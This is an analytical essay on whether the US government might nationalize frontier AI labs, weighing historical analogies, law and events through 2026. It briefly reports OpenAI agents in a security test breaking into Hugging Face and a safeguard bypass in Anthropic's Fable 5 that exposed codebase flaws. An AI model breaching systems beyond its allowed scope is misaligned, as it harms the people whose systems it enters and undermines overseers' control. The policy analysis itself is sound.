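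The readers seem right about the price. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, its existing shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, so a bare majority would have cost about $550 billion before any premium. That is less than 2 percent of GDP, and Congress approved several times as much within weeks during Covid. A buyer would also take on the company's contracts, including nearly $900 billion in computing commitments, but it would get the computing power in return. The government would not have to own Nvidia either. The Army ordered equipment for Oak Ridge from General Electric and Westinghouse without taking them over.

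Convergence Analysis has the better argument about motive. If officials can get what they want from a law or a contract, they have little reason to spend $550 billion and start a fight with shareholders. Ownership makes more sense if a company keeps evading government orders, or if the government wants the profits. The readers fall back on predicting something that looks much like nationalization, but this would usually be state direction, which would not satisfy a forecast about ownership.

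The political obstacle looks lower than it did in 2024. President Trump said in June 2026 that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). One proposal would have OpenAI donate shares to a public wealth fund, so no one would have to set a price. But such stakes would probably be small, and a company that gives away a few percent of its shares may be hoping to prevent a takeover.

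Nationalization still faces organized resistance. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for political control, and sometimes for public ownership. If so, current calls to nationalize AI are weak evidence that the government will do it, because most of those technologies stayed in private hands in the United States.

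### Researchers who can leave

Occupying an AI lab might not get an army leading models the way occupying a steel mill can get it steel, because some of what the lab knows exists only in its employees' heads. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, writes that training such a model follows no fixed recipe and thinks a handful of researchers can separate a leading lab from an average one. Meta hired top researchers with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars each and still hadn't caught up by early 2026.

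AI researchers can leave easily. California doesn't enforce noncompete agreements, and many of the most valuable researchers are already rich. In a fictional scenario by jhallard, the Pentagon forces Anthropic to train a version of its model that no longer refuses military requests. Employees stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves, so the job takes twice as long as usual. Three or four senior researchers resign within a month. Investors lower the company's valuation, and the government guarantees its computing contracts in exchange for board seats. Classified work then divides the staff into those with security clearances and those without, and the government ends up controlling a lab that has fallen behind its competitors.

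Nobody has measured how much know-how the lab would lose. The model weights, code and records would stay, so it could keep running its current models and probably make small improvements. But it would lose some of its ability to train the next models. That ability could be most of what the government wanted, since free models catch up with the current ones within months.

Los Alamos lost many of its senior scientists to universities after the war. When the Atomic Energy Commission took over in 1947, it found few usable bombs and too few people trained to assemble them. The laboratory recovered, but it had time to because no American competitor could legally build a bomb and the Soviet Union was still two years from its first test. A nationalized AI lab would have competitors only months behind, and they might employ its former researchers.

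Civil service pay would make departures more likely. Schneier and Sanders would put researchers at the nationalized labs they propose on that pay, and say that anyone dissatisfied can go elsewhere. The general federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year. The government could avoid that limit by having a contractor run the labs, as it already does at Los Alamos, where the scientists are not civil servants.

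Security clearances could also remove the labs' many foreign researchers on work visas, and jhallard suggests that officials could use visas and clearances to steer them toward cooperative companies. The wartime Army made exceptions for people it badly needed. Fermi, an Italian citizen until 1944, ran the most important experiment in the plutonium program while the United States was at war with Italy.

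Manhattan Project scientists mostly stayed because they thought they were racing Hitler. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only one to quit on grounds of conscience, after he learned in late 1944 that Germany had no bomb program to deter. AI researchers would probably also ask what a government project was for. Some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic already want to stop training new models, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's repost of an Axios article. They might stay if the government took over to slow development, but would probably leave if it took over to build weapons faster.

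Staff may become less of an obstacle to nationalization as AI improves, because the labs are trying to automate their own research. According to jhallard, a lab that needs 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce, but one run by 15 executives with automated research looks like an ordinary defense contractor. Anthropic says its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly do its research, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Its prospectus still lists failure to keep key staff as a risk, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

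Officials are most likely to consider a takeover when AI can do most of a researcher's work, which is also when researchers would have the least power to prevent one. So even if researchers leaving would ruin a takeover today, it might not in 2030.

### A race with one runner

In 1942 the United States was fighting a total war, and the government could hide the bomb project inside the war effort. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave the War Department what the Congressional Research Service calls essentially a "blank check", although they knew almost nothing about the project. An early estimate had put its cost at about $148 million through 1944, but the final cost was fifteen times that. A peacetime program of the same size would have to survive public hearings, annual budgets and complaints about the overrun.

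Competition with China has not produced anything like those conditions. The two countries trade, and many Americans worry more about AI taking their jobs than about a Chinese attack. But Washington can be frightened without a war, and its past fears have not always been accurate.

Haydn Belfield, then a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued in 2022 that the United States was racing for the bomb against a country that had already left the race. In June 1942, German officials decided against a crash program to build one. They expected it to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the workers and materials for other weapons. Belfield adds that the physicist Werner Heisenberg couldn't rule out that a chain reaction would ignite the atmosphere, although that story comes mainly from the memoirs of Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments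 minister. German scientists continued with a small research program, and the United States committed itself to full-scale plants six months later, in December 1942.

His other main example is the "missile gap". In the late 1950s, American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of missiles able to reach the United States. A 1961 estimate put the number at four, compared with about forty American ones. Belfield wants AI researchers to check that a rival is really racing before they call for their own sprint. He also warns about secrecy, because officials classified the 1961 estimate above top secret, which helped the myth persist.

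His history implies that a perceived race can be enough to start a government project. So even proof that China has no secret AGI program would not rule out an American one. Officials can also underestimate a rival, as they did when they expected the Soviet Union to take about a decade to build its first bomb.

But wartime fear of Germany led to state-owned plants and then a legal monopoly, while the missile gap led to larger contracts with private companies such as Convair, which built the Atlas missile, and Martin, which built the Titan. Belfield himself doubts that the United States would have made the same effort on the bomb without the war. A peacetime scare about China is more like the missile gap, so it is better evidence for a sudden increase in spending than for nationalization.

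### What the law allows

Four parts of American law matter most for a takeover. None of them forbids nationalization outright.

| Legal source | What it permits | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Takings clause of the Fifth Amendment | Taking private property for public use | The government must pay just compensation |
| Defense Production Act (1950) | Putting defense orders ahead of others, allocating scarce materials, and making loans and purchases | The power to requisition and condemn property lapsed in 1953 |
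| Section 18 of the 1948 draft law | Taking over a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders | It covers "articles or materials" that Congress has authorized for the armed forces, and the owner gets compensation |
| Steel seizure ruling (1952) | Seizures that Congress has authorized | The president can't seize an industry without authority from Congress or the Constitution |

The takings clause mostly determines how much the government would have to pay. Courts usually set compensation at market value and try to ignore any rise or fall that the taking itself caused, so officials couldn't count on paying less by scaring investors first. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the clause, and a lab's model weights would probably qualify. In 1949 it ruled that the government owed an Omaha laundry compensation for the customers it lost while the Army was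 using its plant. Temporarily seizing an AI company could also be expensive, because its customers could quickly switch to a competitor. Ackerman's proposal to pay the owners nothing would almost certainly fail in court.

The Defense Production Act gives the president a quick way to control which orders a company fills first. Officials could use it to put the Pentagon ahead of other customers for chips or computing time. Executives who willfully disobey an order risk up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. But the Act's regulations let a company turn down a priority order for something it doesn't normally supply. A lab could argue that a model stripped of its safeguards is a new product, and the Pentagon's February 2026 threat to use the Act against Anthropic didn't settle whether it is.

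Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against him, 6–3, in June. In an influential concurring opinion, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that the president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when he acts against its wishes. Truman was in the weakest position, because in 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labor disputes and had decided against it.

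This case stops a president from seizing an industry alone, though people sometimes cite it as proof that the government can't do so at all. Congress could pass a law to take over the frontier labs, as long as it paid for them. It has already authorized seizures in section 18, which descends from the wartime laws that backed up military orders. No court has decided whether a trained model is an "article" or a data center is a "plant". A president who wanted to test the section could place a military order with a lab and, if the lab refused, send in the Army's managers.

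The law therefore affects how a takeover would happen more than whether it could. A president acting quickly would start with orders and contracts. Permanent ownership would require either a willing seller or an act of Congress, and probably an appropriation in both cases.

### What could change quickly

A war with China would make the situation much more like 1942. Anthropic's prospectus lists its dependence on TSMC's factories in Taiwan as a significant vulnerability, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. If fighting stopped the shipments, the chips already in American data centers would be nearly irreplaceable, and the president could start allocating them at once. Congress would approve money with fewer questions, and more researchers would be willing to do military work. But the labs would still have shareholders, so temporary government control, as with the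 railways in 1917, would be much more likely than lasting ownership.

An AI catastrophe in peacetime would change the politics first. Ten weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress passed a law that made airport screening, which private security firms had done for the airlines, a federal job. The airlines stayed private. After a disaster caused by a stolen or runaway model, Congress might similarly take over security at the labs and leave the rest of the business alone. If the cause was an open-weight model that anyone could download, taking over the labs would do little to prevent another disaster.

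A catastrophe could also bankrupt a lab. According to Nolan, Anthropic tells investors that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover the harm. Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear reactors, because insurers wouldn't cover a serious accident. The reactors stayed private, and the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the industry's liability at $560 million per accident and committed the government to paying most of that amount.

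Financial collapse would do the most to lower the barriers to government ownership. Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its computing costs are fixed, so it could run short of cash quickly if growth stalled. By the end of 2026 it expected to owe SpaceX's AI business about $3.1 billion a month, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The company isn't obviously close to failure. Most of its $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of 2026 came from items outside its operations, some of them connected with convertible bonds, and its operating loss in the third quarter was only $567 million.

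The shares would then be cheap, and the owners might ask for help instead of going to court. In 2009, for example, the government took about 61 percent of the reorganized General Motors, and it sold its last shares in 2013. Google DeepMind would be a less likely candidate, because Alphabet can cover its costs with advertising revenue.

If a lab collapsed because customers had decided that AI wasn't worth the price, the military reason for a takeover would also weaken. A richer company might buy the failed lab before the government did. Lasting state ownership would be most likely if a lab ran out of money while officials still believed its next model could decide a war. The government could then buy the lab from willing sellers at a low price, and it would have a military reason to keep it, which it never had with General Motors.

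## Test the analogy against events since 2024

By December 2026, no frontier lab had run out of money, and no government had bought or seized one. But since 2024 the US government had dealt with the labs as a customer, a regulator and a possible shareholder. There were enough of these dealings for forecasters to check which past case its behavior most resembles.

### What each past case would lead one to expect

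| Past case | What a forecaster who relied on it would expect | What would surprise that forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Officials merge rival efforts, pay for the work and keep it secret | Labs that keep competing, with private money and foreign customers |
| Computing and the internet | Agencies buy from private firms, which sell similar products to everyone else | Officials who stop a firm from selling |
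| Biotechnology | Safety rules, some of them voluntary, for firms that stay private | Officials who want fewer safeguards |
| Space | Officials set a goal and pay contractors to reach it | Companies that choose the goal and pay for it themselves |

The Manhattan Project also ran on contracts, so a contract between the Pentagon and a lab fits every row. More useful questions are who set the goal, who paid, and whether the firm could still sell to others. Anyone writing these expectations now already knows how events turned out, so a good fit is weaker evidence than the same prediction would have been in 2024.

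### The Manhattan Project as an official label

Officials have used the Manhattan Project's name more often than its methods. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress create and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission listed only two specific steps. Congress would give the executive branch authority and money for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. The Pentagon would give AI suppliers its highest priority rating, so manufacturers would have to fill the suppliers' orders first. These steps amount to government purchasing backed by compulsory orders. The commission didn't list a merger of the labs, a secret site or public ownership, and Congress hasn't created the program.

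Energy Secretary Chris Wright, whose department runs the national laboratories that grew out of the wartime project, called AI a second Manhattan Project in early 2025. In an executive order on November 24, 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an effort to speed up scientific research with AI, and compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The mission involves 15 federal agencies working with industry, universities and the national laboratories, according to the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*.

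Trump told the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers, scientific data and automated laboratories into one platform, and to use it to train models for work in fields such as fusion, materials and biotechnology. The department's first awards, in December 2025, totaled about $320 million, less than 0.05% of what four technology companies planned to invest in 2026. The department also signed agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

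AI developers have since committed $2.4 billion worth of computing to the Genesis Mission, according to the Townhall column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026). That is more than seven times the value of the first federal awards. In 1943 the government paid for plants that private firms ran, but in the Genesis Mission private firms are supplying computing for government research.

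The Genesis Mission looks more like the government's early support for scientific computing than like a project to build AGI. It shows that officials find the Manhattan Project label useful, but it is very weak evidence that they will take over the AI labs.

### The Pentagon and a supplier that refused

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in early 2026 is a better test, because a company turned down what the military wanted. Anthropic had a $200 million defense contract, and its model Claude was the first AI authorized for classified networks, according to Dubach. The company refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to use the model for every lawful purpose and gave the company until February 27 to agree. He threatened to compel it under the Defense Production Act or to designate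 it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary could use to sabotage military systems.

These threats contradict each other. The first implies that the military can't do without Anthropic, and the second implies that it can't safely use Anthropic's products.

Anthropic still refused. Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon went ahead with the designation but didn't issue the order it had threatened. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic sued in March, and later that month a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation under a separate law while it considered the case.

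In May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to run their AI on its classified networks, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Anthropic was not among them.

In 1942, Groves thought DuPont was the right company to build the plutonium plants, and when its managers hesitated, he had to win them over. The Pentagon had more options in 2026. Several companies had similar models, so it replaced the one that refused, much as agencies once chose among computer makers. When labs compete, the government has less need to compel any one of them. Merging the labs would remove that choice, which gives the Pentagon a reason not to want a merger.

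The designation fits this account less well, because a customer who tries to drive away a firm's other business after the firm refuses a request is doing more than purchasing. The comparison with biotechnology also fits the dispute badly, because defense officials were asking for fewer safeguards.

### Shares in chipmakers and labs

In August 2025, the US government took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants it had already awarded but mostly not yet paid. It got no board seat. None of the American technology programs since the 1940s is a good precedent for this minority shareholding. Britain's stakes in its merged computer company in 1968 and in Celltech in 1980 are closer precedents.

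The government had not announced a stake in a frontier lab by early December 2026, though politicians in both parties had discussed one. In June, Trump called public stakes in AI companies "a partnership with the American public," according to R&D World. In November he floated a federal stake in Nvidia, according to Horowitz's opinion column *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*. Senator Sanders's proposal for 50 percent stakes goes much further than anything Trump has suggested, but Congress hasn't passed it.

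These plans would give the public part of the companies' value while the companies kept selling their models. By contrast, Congress took ownership of bomb plants in 1946 to keep everyone else out of the business. A forecaster who expects the state to own part of a lab can cite the Intel deal and Trump's remarks, but neither makes the Manhattan Project a better guide.

### How the government took Fable 5 offline

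The government did overrule a lab in June 2026. On June 12, three days after launching Claude Fable 5, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using Fable 5 or the more powerful Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the directive came from the Commerce Department. To comply, Anthropic had to switch both models off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), although the government had not ordered a complete shutdown.

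Most public information about the reason comes from Anthropic, which was not neutral. The company says the letter gave no details, but it understood that officials had heard of a way around Fable's safeguards. A user could learn the flaws in a particular codebase by asking the model to read it and fix them. Anthropic says other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same, and that applying this standard to every company would essentially stop new releases. It also says the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided it acts under a law with a fair and transparent process.

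Anthropic restored access on July 1, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. The suspension had lasted 19 days.

The order counts as a short period of state direction, because officials overruled Anthropic on what it could sell while its investors kept all their shares. It doesn't fit the scale neatly, since it wasn't a published rule for all labs and didn't make Anthropic take on new work. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, calls the order the first known use of export controls of this kind.

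The nuclear comparison has some support here, since Congress also tried to keep atomic knowledge from foreigners. But the old export rules on encryption are a closer match because they also covered commercial software.

Trump's early policy on AI chips also differs from how the US treated the bomb. Dubach notes that in December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China chips equivalent to its H200 in return for a 25 percent cut. Truman is very unlikely to have sold the Soviet Union enriched uranium on those terms. Policy may have tightened since then. *I Actually Do Think It Was A Coup* (Day, 2026), a polemical column, mentions a new chip rule that Washington filed in November 2026 with the stated aim of stopping China.

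The government has become more secretive in how it tests models. An executive order that Trump signed on June 2 tells officials to run secret benchmarks and gives them access to new models before anyone else, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. But R&D World reports that the government review, up to 30 days before release, is voluntary for the labs. Trump had been due to sign a version with a 90-day window on May 21, but he cancelled a few hours beforehand after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks called him to object. In 1942 no company had a commercial product that a security review could delay, so none had this reason to object.

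### The response to the summer's AI agent incidents

Aschenbrenner expected "genuinely terrifying demonstrations" of AI, such as the autonomous hacking of critical systems, to help persuade Washington to start an AGI project. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models. The target was a technology company rather than a power grid, but the incident was otherwise close to his example.

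What followed resembled the early years of genetic engineering more than those of the atomic bomb. More than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter urging the industry to "pace the frontier," according to Townhall, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress. Scientists in the field were also the first to call for caution about genetic engineering in the 1970s. Many AI researchers in 2026 were worried about what their own companies were building, whereas the physicists of 1939 had warned that someone else might build the weapon first.

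On September 29, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House accord. The companies agreed to internal controls, outside auditors and independent evaluators inside their labs. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding," according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026). Biotechnology companies had also followed the NIH guidelines without being legally required to. But NIH could withhold grants from universities that broke its rules, while the accord gives officials no comparable penalty.

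Congress has worked on ways for the government to stop AI models rather than on a plan to build one. Before the midterm elections, senators from both parties were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of models it considered unsafe, with a right to challenge the decision in court. In the House, a Democrat and a Republican filed an AI Kill Switch Act that would let the homeland security secretary order companies to slow, suspend or shut down AI products. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), a partisan article that draws partly on Reuters, describes both bills. Democrats won control of Congress in November and plan more AI bills when they take over in January.

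The Senate bill would be regulation, as long as it set one published standard for every developer. An order under the House bill would be state direction. Neither bill would make the government an owner. Both could also fail, as all of the 1977 bills to regulate private genetic engineering did.

### The Super Intelligence Force and Nvidia's chief executive

On October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI in general, so the name doesn't mean the force will build a superintelligence. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

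The Super Intelligence Force has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, and it isn't a research laboratory. Its name and the choice of an intelligence chief make it sound like a military project, and Trump had said he would model it on the Space Force, but Congress created the Space Force as a branch of the military and gives it a budget. The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, so its report is due around February 1, 2027.

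In Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Clayton rejects a pause in AI development and compares his task to aviation, where he says the government promoted both the industry and safety. The aviation precedent from the 1920s and 1930s suggests licensing and government contracts for private airlines, so the official in charge has chosen an analogy that doesn't point to a takeover.

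People who expect an AI Manhattan Project could reasonably reply that Roosevelt also began with a committee, and that its first report led to only $6,000 in funding. So until the force reports, it is weak evidence about which past case is the best guide. The Manhattan Project will look like a better guide if the force recommends that Congress pay for one central effort, and computing and biotechnology will look like better guides if it recommends testing and federal contracts.

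The Justice Department set up its own task force in November to protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organizations and fraud, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). So far, the department is offering prosecutors, whereas Aschenbrenner had expected the government to vet researchers and guard data centers.

Officials also involved themselves in who runs Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. Trump said he had talked to the board and "convinced them." The Washington Post reported that Pentagon leaders had discussed threatening Nvidia with the Defense Production Act, but the Pentagon said those discussions "never happened" (Cook, 2026, *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*). Even in the Post's account, officials only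 discussed a threat. If Trump did change the board's mind, he influenced a private company's most important appointment without owning shares or issuing an order. The nearest precedent is at RCA, a private radio company, where an admiral attended board meetings for the government.

### Which events tell the cases apart

The table below places the main events on the scale of state control. Some fall under the scale's lowest level because the government neither bought anything nor imposed a rule.

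| Event | Level of control | Past cases it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Intel stake, August 2025 | Minority shareholding | None of the American ones |
| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | Purchasing, plus computers the state already owned | Computing |
| Pentagon replaces Anthropic, February and March 2026 | Purchasing, with a penalty for refusing | Mostly computing |
| Agreements for classified networks, May 2026 | Purchasing | Nearly all |
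| Fable 5 directive, June 2026 | State direction for 19 days | Encryption, and partly the bomb |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Below the scale | Biotechnology |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Below the scale | Nearly all |
| Pressure over Nvidia's chief executive, November 2026 | Informal influence | RCA |

Some invented numbers show why the rows differ in value. Suppose a forecaster begins by thinking that the bomb and computing are equally likely to be the better guide. If the bomb is, the forecaster thinks there was a 20 percent chance that the Pentagon would replace Anthropic instead of compelling it. If computing is, the chance was 80 percent. After the dispute, the bomb's share falls from 50 percent to

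0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.20.

The eight agreements for classified networks would barely change that figure, because the Pentagon would probably have signed them whichever case is the better guide.

Of the four analogies, the space program fits events since 2024 worst. The US government has set no AI goal comparable to landing on the moon, and the labs choose their own aims and raise most of their own money. The Manhattan Project analogy fits poorly on consolidation and public funding, and a little better on secrecy. The computing and biotechnology analogies each explain some of what has happened, but neither would have led anyone to expect the government's stake in Intel or the Fable directive.

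A secret project could be missing from this record, as the Manhattan Project would have been in 1943. The government could hide a small program that runs private models for intelligence work, and the agreements for classified networks make such a program plausible. It would have much more trouble hiding a merger. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so it has to tell investors about a change of ownership.

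### China, India and the Gulf states

China comes closest to state direction. Since 2023, it has required companies to pass a security review and register before offering many AI services to the public. State-backed investors also hold 1 percent stakes in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, both of which develop leading models. The government gets much of the control it wants while private investors own most of the business. This arrangement would count against a forecast that competition between the United States and China must end in nationalization in both countries.

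India has mostly relied on purchasing and subsidies. In 2024, its government approved about $1.25 billion for a national AI program. It pays private data center operators to provide cheap computing to researchers and start-ups, and it chose a private company, Sarvam AI, to build an Indian language model.

State ownership of AI developers is most common in the Gulf. A government research institute in Abu Dhabi built the Falcon models, and Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up the AI company HUMAIN in 2025. Neither government took its developer from private owners. Both had money but few private labs, so they created their own, as the US government did at Oak Ridge. Both governments still depend on American companies for chips. According to Dubach, in November 2025 the Trump administration authorized the sale of 70,000 advanced chips to HUMAIN and the Abu Dhabi AI company G42.

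State-owned AI developers therefore already exist, and they could make a loosely worded forecast about "governments" come true. But their existence is almost no evidence that the United States will take over OpenAI.

### Aschenbrenner's dates so far

Dubach's scorecard of Aschenbrenner's forecasts covers events up to May 2026, before the Fable directive, the attack on Hugging Face and the accord. The table updates the main dated forecasts to December. Aschenbrenner usually gave a range of years, so a forecast is overdue only once the last year in its range has ended.

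| Marker in *Situational Awareness* | His date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI brings technology companies more than $100 billion a year | 2025–26 | Met for the industry as a whole |
| Models beat people with doctorates at raw problem-solving | 2025–26 | Met on tests |
| Companies worth $10 trillion | 2025–26, by implication | Not met by May, probably missed |
| Key AGI breakthroughs leak to China | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | Unclear |
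| Washington's mood turns somber, and officials ask whether they need an AGI Manhattan Project | 2026–27 | Partly met, not yet overdue |
| Models trained on clusters costing more than $100 billion, and agents that widely automate software engineering | 2027–28 | Not yet due |
| A government project under way, with its core researchers at a secure location | Late 2026 to 2028 | Not yet due |
| The labs merge and Congress appropriates trillions | No separate date, but part of the project | Not yet due |

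Anthropic's annualized revenue alone had reached $81 billion by October 2026, so the industry's AI revenue has almost certainly passed $100 billion. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 94.3 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, according to Dubach. Specialists with doctorates had scored roughly 65 to 70 percent. Nvidia was worth $5.2 trillion in May, about half the third marker's threshold.

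The prediction about leaks is harder to score because a successful theft might stay secret for years. Aschenbrenner wrote in June 2024 that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). Chinese companies did release strong models in that period, but Dubach thinks they relied on published papers and reverse engineering.

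Officials in Washington have become more worried about AI. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, September 2026) described the administration's June directives as a sign of a "more cautious, custodial stance." Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (Common Dreams). But Aschenbrenner expected frightened officials to conclude that the government had to build the technology itself, whereas some of the most frightened politicians in 2026 wanted nobody to build it. A ban would be more like ending the American biological weapons program than starting the Manhattan Project.

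The administration and its critics therefore disagree about whether to slow AI down, but neither side has made a government takeover of AI development its main policy. Part of what Aschenbrenner expected to trigger a government project has happened, but the government has not responded as he expected. He could say that the incidents so far have been too mild, and his deadline for the project is still two years away.

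The Manhattan Project's timetable also suggests that it may be too early to judge his forecast. Roosevelt approved Bush's report 27 months after Sachs brought him Einstein's letter. The same interval, counted from the commission's recommendation in November 2024, ends in February 2027, so the lack of a project in December 2026 is weak evidence that there won't be one. Counted from the publication of *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, it ended in September 2026.

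## Combine past cases and causes in one forecast

Events since 2024 haven't settled which past case is the best guide, so a forecaster still has to use several. It is hard to give the Manhattan Project appropriate weight without settling on a forecast before considering the other cases. One way to do this is to collect past cases by a fixed procedure, then use them as evidence about each step that would lead to nationalization.

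### A routine for choosing analogues

In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2004) suspected that people who forecast by analogy tend to find one case that supports what they already expect and then stop looking. In their example, the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, after comparing the site with a single British port, Milford Haven, which hadn't been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 the tanker *Sea Empress* ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

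Their alternative, structured analogies, divides the work between an administrator and a group of experts, ideally at least five. The administrator writes a short description of the situation and, where possible, lists the outcomes it could have. Each expert describes as many similar cases as they can before assessing how similar they are. The expert then notes the similarities and differences, rates each case's similarity from 0 to 10, and matches its outcome to one on the list. The administrator turns the answers into a forecast using a rule chosen in advance. Green and Armstrong used the outcome of the case each expert rated most similar.

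They tested the method on eight real conflicts, including a hostile bid for a telephone company, a nurses' pay dispute and a military standoff over a dam. They disguised the conflicts, offered three to six possible outcomes for each, and threw out the answers of experts who recognized a conflict. Some experts predicted the outcome however they liked, while others used the method.

| Who or what made the forecast | Forecasts | Share correct |
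|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | None | 28% |
| Experts without structured analogies | 106 | 32% |
| Experts with structured analogies | 97 | 46% |
| Those who thought of one analogue | 53 | 38% |
| Those who thought of two or more | 44 | 56% |
| Those with two or more, and direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60% |

The routine was more accurate than unaided experts in seven of the eight conflicts. In the nurses' dispute, the experts were right 73 percent of the time and the routine 57 percent. In the telephone company conflict, the routine was right only 8 percent of the time, while guessing would have been right 25 percent of the time.

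The experts also made their own predictions after filling in their sheets, and 42 percent of these were right. In 22 cases, an expert's prediction contradicted their own analogues. Those predictions were right 25 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the rule. A forecaster who carefully lists cases but then follows a hunch may therefore lose much of the benefit of listing them.

Green and Armstrong also found that using every analogue was less accurate than using the closest one alone. They tried four rules, which either counted the analogues or weighted them by similarity, and each got 39 or 40 percent of forecasts correct. So one case may be a reasonable guide if the forecaster has first made a real effort to find others.

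These figures are tentative because they come from only eight conflicts and Green and Armstrong didn't assign experts to the two methods at random. Experts who can think of several analogues may simply be better forecasters, although those with more years in conflict management were slightly less accurate. In a later test on events such as conflicts and epidemics, *Relative performance of methods for forecasting special events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2015) found that structured analogies improved average accuracy by only 5.1 percent over unaided judgment.

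### When no case is close

The 60 percent accuracy probably doesn't carry over to forecasts of AGI nationalization. Pay disputes and takeover bids happen every year, so an expert can easily have lived through several, but nobody has lived through a government takeover of a technology like AGI. An administrator could recruit officials who worked on the General Motors rescue in 2009 or negotiated with Anthropic in 2026, but hardly anyone who worked on the Manhattan Project is still alive.

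An expert's sheet for AI might look like the one below. The ratings are invented.

| Analogue | Main similarity | Main difference | Rating | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio, 1917–20 | A young private industry that the Navy thought vital | The country was at war | 7 | Temporary state direction and some state ownership |
| Atomic bomb, 1942–46 | Fear that a rival would get a decisive weapon first | No private industry to take over | 6 | State monopoly |
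| SAGE air defense network | A computer system that might decide whether cities survived | The government was the main source of money | 5 | Purchasing |
| General Motors, 2009 | A very large private company | It was bankrupt and had little military importance | 3 | Temporary state ownership |

Under Green and Armstrong's rule, this expert predicts temporary government control, as with radio. If the expert raises the bomb's similarity rating by two points, the prediction becomes a permanent state monopoly. The rule also doesn't give the predicted outcome a probability. If two experts in ten predict state ownership, that share reflects how they rate similarity, and nobody has checked whether such shares match how often the predicted outcomes occur.

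The sheet is still worth filling in for AI because the forecaster has to write down why each case is similar and how it differs. Those notes can help with a forecast based on causes.

### Three steps to state ownership

One forecast is that the US government will own at least one frontier lab by the end of 2030, under the strict definition given earlier. If the motive is military, three things have to happen first.

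1. Officials come to see AI as militarily decisive.
2. They judge that weaker controls, such as contracts, rules and orders, aren't enough.
3. They carry a takeover through before the deadline.

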